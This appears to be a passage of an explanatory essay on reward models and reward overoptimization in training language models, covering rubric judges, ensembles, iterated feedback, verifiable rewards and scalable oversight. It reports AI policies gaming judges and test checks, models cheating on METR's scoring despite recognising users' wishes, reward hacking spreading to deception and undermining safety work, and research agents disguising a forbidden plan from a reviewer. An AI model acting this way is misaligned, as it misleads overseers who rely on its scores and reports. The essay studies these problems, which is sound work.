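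A plain scalar model trained on the same data was still more accurate on questions with checkable answers, at 66.7 percent against 63.2 for the best version of the new judge. The correct choices used in training also came from existing preference data and labelled responses, so the method gets more use out of earlier judgements but does not replace them. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with their judge. There is reason to wait for that test, because in Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments the more accurate reasoning judges usually produced the worse policies.

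### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can give the judge a rubric for each prompt instead of letting it choose its own principles. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models used reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged a 7-billion-parameter policy's responses. In the most successful version, it read the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

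This produced relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on the same judge's unaided scores. A smaller experiment with HealthBench prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| HealthBench score after training | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
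| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Either kind of help added about 8 points, and both together added 12. Rubrics written by people scored 34.8 percent, so models can write criteria about as well as people if they have a good answer to work from. Model-written rubrics were clearly worse without the reference answers, which here took the place of expert knowledge.

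GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so a policy that had learned to exploit its judge would have scored well on that test too. Exploiting the judge could not explain the gain on multiple-choice questions, however.

### Do policies exploit rubrics?

A policy trained with an AI judge can learn to get credit it has not earned. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to check its verdicts. Every 25 training steps, it took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. During training, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science.

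With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, the share did not rise, staying between 15 and 28 percent. Medical policies trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while those trained with the strong judge were still improving when training ended. This is good evidence that a better judge delays overoptimization.

Even with the strong judge, the policies learned to exploit the rubric itself. The three checkers preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of medical prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but they preferred the original policy on 78.4 percent when they compared answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer,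 and less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors or other faults. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what a good one should contain. The rubrics were supposed to make the reward more explicit, but they still had the problem of missing attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described.

No people rated these answers, so the finding against the trained policy also comes from AI judges. But a separate study found a similar decline using a different checker. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to new medical and scientific questions every 20 steps. On the medical questions, Claude's scores peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's scores rose to 72 percent. On the scientific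 questions, Claude's scores fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent. Ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step reduced this fall from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best.

Yang and colleagues point out that a judge has to grade every response at every step, and that their stronger model cost 20 times as much as the weaker one. Developers therefore have a continuing reason to train against a judge they know is worse. Cheaper computation makes a good judge less expensive, but it also lets developers optimize more against that judge.

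### How judgement might keep pace

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed addressing this problem with recursive reward modeling, in which AI helpers, themselves trained by reward modeling, assist a person in judging a more capable agent. Suppose the agent designs computer chips. Few people could tell a good design from a bad one, but one helper could estimate the chip's speed, another could estimate its heat output, and a third could search for security flaws. Each helper's task is narrower than designing the chip, so a person may be able to judge the helper's work, or have still simpler helpers judge it. The person then uses the helpers' reports to judge the design, and the agent's reward model learns from that judgement.

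The scheme assumes that evaluation is easier than production at every level, and it fails if that is false at any level. A helper can also report only on what someone thought to ask about. Errors may accumulate too. If each round preserves 95 percent of what the user intended, about 60 percent remains after ten rounds.

Weak-to-strong generalization relies instead on what the stronger model already knows. In a 2023 paper of that name, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as a stand-in for a human supervisor. They fine-tuned a much stronger model on the small one's imperfect labels and measured

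share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

The students usually outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to GPT-3.5's performance once the team added a training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers. The students recovered much less of the gap when predicting people's preferences between chatbot responses. That task is reward modeling, where the reply most depends on the method working. A strong model may already have learned in pretraining to tell whether a sentence is grammatical or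 an inference is valid, so weak labels need only indicate which question to answer. Raters' preferences between responses depend more on facts about the raters themselves, and the labels may be the main source of those facts.

A student model may also learn human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes, because pretraining text is full of human mistakes. The student can ignore labels that look like noise, but it may treat a widespread human misconception as the intended answer.

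In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied how well oversight works as the system being overseen becomes more capable than its overseer. They modelled oversight as a contest between the two, using games that included debate and finding hidden flaws in code, and rated both sides on an Elo scale. The overseer succeeded less often as the gap in general capability grew, at a rate that differed between games. The researchers also analysed chains in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one.

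To illustrate what a chain of overseers can achieve, suppose that an overseer has 20-to-1 odds of successfully overseeing an equally capable system, that every 400 Elo points of disadvantage divide those odds by ten, and that the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. The chain succeeds only if oversight succeeds at every link.

| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Chance that one link works | Chance that all work |
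|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 400 | 67% | 44% |
| 4 | 200 | 86% | 56% |
| 8 | 100 | 92% | 51% |

Smaller steps help at first, but beyond some point the extra links add more risk of failure than the smaller steps remove. Under these assumptions, no chain succeeds much more than half the time. The result depends heavily on the overseer's advantage against an equally capable opponent, and would be better if that advantage were larger. A reward model also has to win repeatedly, because a policy makes thousands of attempts and training reinforces the ones that get past it.

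### Shared blind spots

The main objection to AI feedback is that the judge and the policy are often similar models trained on similar text, so the judge may overlook the mistakes that the policy tends to make. Some of this bias is favouritism towards a model's own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models gave their own summaries higher scores than other models' summaries, even where people saw no difference in quality. Models that were better at recognizing their own writing favoured it more.

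Developers can reduce favouritism by taking the judge from a different family, but this does not help with mistakes that most models share. When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 unearned credits by cause, they found nearly the same mixture of causes for both judges, although the weaker judge had made about seven times as many. Both accepted some answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, and both sometimes treated a claim as stated when the answer only hinted at it. They take this as a sign that rubric checking in general has limits. That conclusion may be too broad, since OpenAI made both judges and the model that described the failures for sorting. The method also counts a credit as unearned only if all three checkers reject it, so it misses mistakes that the checkers share with the judge.

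Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If three judges each independently miss 10 percent of serious flaws, all three will miss only one flaw in 1,000. But if half of each judge's misses are flaws that every model misses, the panel will miss at least 50 in 1,000. Optimization will then push the policy toward those flaws, because they go unpenalized. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reliably produced this kind of exploitation by planting known biases in a judge.

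AI feedback can be useful despite this objection. Lee and colleagues' policy acted as its own judge, the most extreme case of a shared blind spot, and people still judged that it had improved. Its feedback was good enough to learn from, at least under moderate optimization. But developers need some evidence from outside the model family to find the errors such a judge misses. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes work on combining abundant, biased AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data. People then make far fewer judgements, but the remaining ones matter more because they are the only check on errors the models share.

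### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems can judge outputs, they might also take over finding and repairing the faults left by training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper associated with Anthropic. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and shared their results.

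Each method's score was the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that closed 40 percent of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10 percent on the other would score 20 percent, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero. This made it harder to win by exploiting a single benchmark, which mattered because agents that optimized only one found methods that did not generalize. When agents optimized the full set, the top method for every failure also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

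The team also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted a written idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by chance. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities, a problem that a single round of revision might have fixed. The experiment shows that persistent trial and error works well when a score is available, but it is weak evidence about whose judgement is better.

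A second experiment comes closer to AI systems supervising their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But Sonnet had been optimizing for that same audit, which covers only those failures, and the capability gap between the two models was tiny.

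Monitoring flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but some agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so a model was checking copies of itself, and the true rate could be higher.

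People had also chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks to represent them. Chen and colleagues name new or rare failures as the first problem for their approach, because an agent has nothing to optimize until somebody notices a fault and finds a way to measure it.

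## What do developers do about it?

Developers repair learned rewards mainly by combining several reward models and by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Both methods reduce overoptimization but usually don't eliminate it. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, some developers have stopped using a learned reward, although policies exploit the checking programs too.

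### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an output that one of them overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues'. Coste's team used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained groups, or ensembles, of five much smaller proxies on its choices. The proxies in each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score.

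The team combined the five scores by taking their average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores.

Suppose all five proxies give response A a score of 2, while four give response B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 8. B has the higher average, 2.4 against 2. But its lowest score is 1, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty for disagreement reduces its reward to −1.5. Both of these cautious methods therefore rank A higher.

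Coste and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With proxies of 44 million parameters, best-of-n sampling reached a gold reward up to about 75 percent higher with an ensemble than with a single proxy. With correct labels, the advantage was about 30 percent. Gold reward did not decline with the cautious methods, even at 12,500 samples per prompt, but it did decline with simple averaging when the labels were noisy.

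Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious ensembles reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Ensembles are attractive because fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. Later work reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three scoring layers that reached about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other variants, including one that averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model.

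### Mistakes that reward models share

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons labelled by people. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

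The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each scored the same 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. Reward models with similar test accuracy can therefore lead a policy to produce different outputs.

This variety made ensembles useful. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time using a single reward model, 87.3 percent using an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90 percent using an ensemble with five separate pretraining runs. But separate pretraining gives up much of the savings that made ensembles attractive.

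The ensembles still did not stop the policies from learning certain habits. In the dialogue data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the share rose to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was instead for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement could not prevent them.

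Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble is a good sign of uncertainty near the training data but a poor one far from it, where all the models may generalize in the same wrong direction. This is compatible with Coste and colleagues' more encouraging result, because their proxies had to copy another reward model and the errors added to the labels were random, the kind an ensemble handles best.

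Shared errors also make overoptimization harder to measure. In their work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one reward model and used the other to check it. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the check may have missed errors the two had in common. In their own experiments, the policy's outputs declined more when judged by a separate language model than when judged by a reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble.

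### New comparisons for a changed policy

An ensemble of reward models makes better use of existing judgements but adds no new information about what people want. Developers can get that information by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, since these are the outputs the reward model now has to score.

Suppose again that optimization raises an overrated kind of response from one in 10,000 of the policy's outputs to half of them. Among 44,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, only about nine will pair such a response with an ordinary one. Among the next 1,000 comparisons, made after optimization, about 500 will include such a pair and show which kind raters prefer. Getting 500 such pairs from the starting policy would take about 2.5 million comparisons.

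New comparisons are less useful if the policy's outputs have lost nearly all their variety. If 99 percent of the outputs are of the overrated kind, only about 20 comparisons in 1,000 will pair one with something else. Bai and colleagues were concerned about this loss, so they showed crowdworkers responses from several versions of the policy at once.

One team updated its assistant roughly once a week. Crowdworkers compared responses from the latest policies, and the team added these judgements to the old ones, trained a new reward model and then a new policy. To test whether the newer data helped because it was newer or only because there was more of it, the team trained two policies on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other used about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons of responses selected by best-of-n sampling, and 15,000 of responses from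 the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

The comparisons must also include examples of good responses. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the more harmful response, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had little data on how to handle a harmful request well. Early policies overoptimized harmlessness, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that it should ask crowdworkers to pick the best response instead.

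### How far repeated rounds can go

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of comparison and retraining. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The team then trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

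In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, even when the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement cannot come from the amount of data alone. Together with Bai and colleagues' test, this is good evidence that recent comparisons are more useful than old ones.

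Training the proxy on the comparisons from every round worked best. But gains diminished after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version. When the team pooled the data, gains may have slowed partly because each round enlarged the dataset by a smaller proportion. The second round doubled the number of comparisons, while the fourth added only a third. By Aouad and colleagues' data law, equal gains require multiplying the data rather than adding the same amount each time.

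A better reward model did not always fix a policy that had exploited a worse one. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting from the original policy each time was more reliable. This discards earlier progress, but recovering it takes only computation.

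The new judgements are the expensive part because in practice people have to judge new outputs after every round, whereas in the simulation a model did this. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the procedure as effective but expensive and time-consuming.

Judging responses also gets harder as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74 percent accuracy for the original models' responses, 70 percent for responses selected by best-of-n sampling, and 67 percent for the updated policies' responses. Developers can have an AI model make the new comparisons, but this does not correct errors that model shares with the reward model.

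### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can avoid collecting new judgements by writing a program that checks whether a result is correct. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. In programming, it ran the model's code on a set of tests. A second rule rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but neither rule specified how to solve a problem.

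For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers. Training then raised or lowered the probability of each one according to its advantage over the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it no human examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor's. Programs scored about 5.3 million answers in the training run. These checks get cheaper as computation does, unlike the rankings by InstructGPT's contractors, which covered about 33,000 prompts.

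DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using neural reward models in reasoning training. It had observed that policies can exploit these models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models, which is the repair described above, takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

The paper's example of the problem is a reward model for helpfulness. As training continued, the helpfulness reward rose while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. Apparently, training with a reward model for general helpfulness can make a policy worse at something the reward model does not measure well.

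Programmed rewards still require some human judgement. Someone must choose the questions, obtain correct answers and write tests that reject wrong solutions. DeepSeek had thousands of competition problems without public tests, so it used one of its language models to write programs that generated tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that correct human submissions failed, and kept ones that exposed errors in faulty submissions. The reliability of these automated tests therefore depended on solutions that people had already written and judged.

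### Where DeepSeek kept a learned reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was good at reasoning but mixed English and Chinese, and its training did little for tasks such as writing. To produce DeepSeek-R1, the company added example responses and further reinforcement learning. The last stage combined three rewards:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward.

Programs computed the reasoning reward, and reward models computed most of the general reward. The language reward was the share of words in the intended language. It slightly reduced performance in a separate test, but DeepSeek kept it because people find consistent language easier to read, a human preference simple enough to write down as a formula.

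DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged. To counter known biases, DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times with the responses in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. It trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

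Even so, DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

This short period came at the end of a stage that greatly improved scores for general responses. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's responses, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 percent. Accuracy on AIME math problems rose only from 78.1 to 79.8 percent, because earlier stages had already trained reasoning heavily.

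Some of the gain on general responses may come from learning to write responses that AI judges score highly. On another such test, Arena-Hard, the score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but DeepSeek had used that test's prompt format to collect judgements for its helpfulness reward model. A different model graded the final test, which makes the result more convincing, though the two models may favour similar responses.

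Developers still use the two kinds of reward for different purposes. In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as the approach for mathematics and programming, and rewards learned from human or AI feedback as the approach for broader human preferences. Developers can use rubrics for some tasks in between, but usually still need a model to judge whether a response meets them.

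### Policies exploit programs too

A program can be consistent and still reward the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues note that most verifiable rewards check only the outcome, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning can receive the same reward as a sound solution. They also describe a more serious problem with agents that use tools, which may be able to interfere with the tests or records that determine their reward. The check is then no longer independent of the policy.

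*Kevin* (2025) gives an example from training models to write faster code for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often reused the reference solution it was supposed to improve on. The paper suggests that such answers may be the only ones to earn a reward when a task is too hard for the model.

Because of the advantage formula, training reinforces cheating most strongly when the model has the fewest honest successes to learn from. If one answer in a group of 16 gets a reward of 1 by cheating and the other 15 get 0, the cheating answer has an advantage of 3.9. If eight answers had succeeded honestly, each would have had an advantage of only 1.

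The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it also found a shortcut. On some tasks it rewrote the simple operations and left alone the ones worth speeding up. The developers then added a stricter rule that gave such answers no reward. Similarly, the game designers kept adding terms to a reward after watching an agent exploit it. Both approaches depend on someone noticing the problem.

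Cheating can also carry over to tasks outside training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on two sets of programming problems that differed from their training task. The models exploited the checks on both sets, but less often on the harder one. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of cheating successfully on harder problems. If so, a low rate of cheating is weak evidence that a model has lost the tendency to cheat.

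The problem persists in more capable models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models sometimes exploited its scoring programs instead of doing the assigned tasks. When asked, models could recognize that this was not what the user wanted, so misunderstanding the request does not fully explain the behavior.

### When cheating spreads

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating, taken from the company's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved deceptively and tried to undermine safety work in other tests. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as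 an agent.

In another version, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. This suggests that this misbehaviour came partly from the model learning cheating as a forbidden act, not just from the shortcuts. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how often it does.

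*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides related evidence from two other models. The researchers changed what each model believed about the preferences of its grader and of other authorities, then measured whose preferences influenced its behaviour more. The tests covered programming tasks and ethical dilemmas.

Training in reward hacking increased the grader's advantage over the user from 29 to 83 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 0 to 7 points in Kimi K2.5. A model can apparently learn to favour whoever controls its reward, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and how developers train it. The researchers suggest measuring this tendency during training as an early warning, though they haven't yet shown that this works.

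Exploitation also distorts tests of finished models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes gave a much higher estimate than counting them as failures.

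METR used its checks to test the model, not to train it, so the result does not show that the model learned to cheat from them. But if developers used such a check as a reward and did not detect the cheating, training would reinforce it.

### What still has to be learned

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly returned to writing objectives by hand. A program can score millions of answers, and its errors are often easier to repair than a reward model's. A developer who learns of a faulty test can correct it directly and run it again, whereas correcting a reward model requires new comparisons and retraining, and may leave similar errors elsewhere. However, an exploited program may give full marks for a long time before anyone notices.

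Programmed rewards work well when a short check captures most of what people want. For a competition problem, checking the answer is nearly enough. A program is harder to check because, besides working, it should be easy to maintain, respect the user's privacy and leave unrelated files alone. Developers can add tests for these requirements, but some depend on what the user would have wanted in that situation.

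DeepSeek acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, so for these it used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. This is a practical way to avoid overoptimization, but it does not meet the reply's requirement that a learned reward keep pace with growing optimization. DeepSeek describes scaling up reinforcement learning for these tasks as an open problem.

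## Is learning the objective really the same lesson?

Developers who use a learned objective follow half of Sutton's advice, because they build in a method for finding out what people value rather than the values themselves. But the systems in Sutton's examples learned how to reach a goal that people had already set. Game results and misrecognized words showed where those systems were wrong, and developers have no equally reliable signal for correcting the goal itself.

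### What carries over

Preference learning fits Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery. Researchers have used much the same loss function to train one reward model to recognize a backflip and another to recognize a helpful answer, and the function contains no facts about either. A developer who wants a different objective uses the same code with different comparisons.

The idea of learning values from data is older than today's chatbots. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares discussed how a system could learn what to value from labelled training data, but he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's 2017 research agenda made the comparison with recognizing cats that Leike and colleagues later used.

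Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made value identification easier than MIRI expected. MIRI used this term for having an explicit function that judges outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. Barnett does not claim that MIRI expected AI to fail to understand human values. Understanding alone would not provide such a function, because a system that understands values might lie about them or stay silent. He thinks GPT-4 came close to providing one, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

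Barnett illustrates the older worry with a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI. Someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. The wish left out almost everything the person cared about. Language models usually supply such unstated conditions. Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI must learn them, and is little evidence of whether alignment is hard. If he is right, the first two premises of the reply are well supported: people can't write their values down, and a general method can learn a fair approximation.

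### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Yudkowsky and Soares answer, according to Barnett, that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. Soares wrote that an AI could of course learn about values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, but "the hard bit is in making it care". MIRI's agenda gives the example of people, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. The complexity of human values still matters on this view, because training has to get all of it into the AI's motives as well as its knowledge.

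Barnett accepts the distinction and does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone. He argues that MIRI used to describe both parts as hard, and that one has turned out easier. A year later he restated the point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models generally do what their users mean, whereas the machines in the older thought experiments carried out a flawed instruction to its logical extreme.

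Barnett remarks that a developer who had the value function could, hypothetically, connect it to a general-purpose maximizer and get a benevolent AI. The disagreement bears on learned rewards at this step, where overoptimization arises because a maximizer selects for outcomes that the function overrates. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand judgement much better than an average human's. That seems fair for an adviser, but the standard is too low for a score that a powerful optimizer is maximizing.

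The cheating that METR reported in 2025 is some evidence for each side. The models could recognize that users would not want it and cheated anyway, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But a developer could try to use the models' knowledge of what users want to judge their behaviour.

We also have reason to expect a model to learn accurate beliefs more easily than good preferences. False beliefs about the world lead to failed predictions, and training on those failures improves the beliefs. But a model can predict equally well with good or bad preferences, so training it to predict better doesn't fix bad ones.

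### What corrects a learned objective?

When statistical methods competed with linguists' rules in speech recognition, researchers could count the words each system got wrong. In chess, they could count wins. These standards existed before either method, and neither method could change them. They made the bitter lesson possible to learn, because even researchers who disliked the general methods could see that they performed better.

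A reward model supplies the standard during training. If it mistakenly gives higher scores to confident answers, the policy becomes more confident and its reward rises, so training appears to be succeeding. Developers discover the mistake only if they consult another source, such as new raters, experts or user complaints.

Speech recognition also relied on human judgement, which narrows the difference between it and reward learning. People listened to recordings and typed the words, and systems trained on these labels work very well. But the typed words were nearly always right, and a second listener could check them. The recordings also came from speakers who wanted to be understood. If a program instead searched all possible sounds for the one that a recognizer would label "yes" with the highest confidence, it might well find a burst of noise. Training a system against a reward model involves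 this kind of search throughout.

Human judgement can serve as an outside standard where raters are reliable and someone can check their work, for instance when they judge whether a summary has swapped two people's roles. It works less well for advice whose effects appear months later, and there may be no agreed way to check it on contested moral questions.

### Search with and without true outcomes

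AlphaZero combined Sutton's two scalable methods, search and learning, and each improved the other. Its network estimated how likely a player was to win from a given position. The search used these estimates to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training the network on the results of finished games improved its estimates, which made the next search better. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who had worked on AlphaGo, and Sutton describe AlphaZero as scaling impressively, and perhaps without limit, with network size, experience and thinking time.

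Sutton uses chess to explain the learned estimate in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. A chess player wants to win but needs to learn from earlier events, such as capturing a piece. A value function predicts the final result from the current position. If a capture raises the prediction, the rise immediately reinforces the move. Sutton thinks people work toward ten-year goals, such as building a company, in the same way.

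A value function resembles a reward model in that both are learned substitutes for something the system can't observe yet. The value function, however, eventually meets the real result. Suppose it gives a type of position a 70 percent chance of winning when the position always loses. After each game, training moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

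new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate).

One loss lowers the estimate to 63 percent, ten losses to 24 percent and twenty to 9 percent. Search speeds up the correction by steering the program toward positions it overrates. The errors most likely to affect its choice of move therefore come up often and get corrected soonest.

With a fixed reward model, the same search does harm. If the reward model scores a bad answer too high, that score never changes, and more search makes the policy more likely to find the answer. Reinforcement learning with PPO also trains a value function, but that function learns to predict the reward model's scores, so correcting it makes it match the reward model more closely, even where the reward model is wrong.

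Developers can restore the correction by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week. The rater's judgement then serves the same purpose as the final result of a game in AlphaZero's training. But AlphaZero could play millions of games without a person judging who had won, whereas each correction here requires a rater to notice the fault.

Programs that check answers can supply corrections much faster. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. The bitter lesson applies well here because the proof system follows fixed rules, and more search doesn't make it more likely to accept an invalid proof.

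### Is preference data human knowledge?

Sutton's essay warns against building human knowledge into a system, and preference data consists of human judgements. When Patel said that people use the essay to justify scaling up language models, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether such models are a case of the lesson. He said they use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of the lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. Sutton presented this as a forecast about the industry.

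Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and then train it on experience, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge was always possible in principle but had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this was because researchers got locked into that approach. He also said mathematics was different, because finding a proof is largely a matter of computation, while a system can learn the consequences of its actions in the world only by observing them. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, supports Patel's suggestion, because it started with human proofs and went far beyond them.

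Sutton also objects that a language model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say and nothing for it to learn from while talking to people. He was speaking of models trained to predict text, and a reward model does give such a system something like a goal. But his test is whether ordinary interaction shows what the right response would have been. A reward learned from stored comparisons fails that test, because a conversation that goes badly doesn't change the reward.

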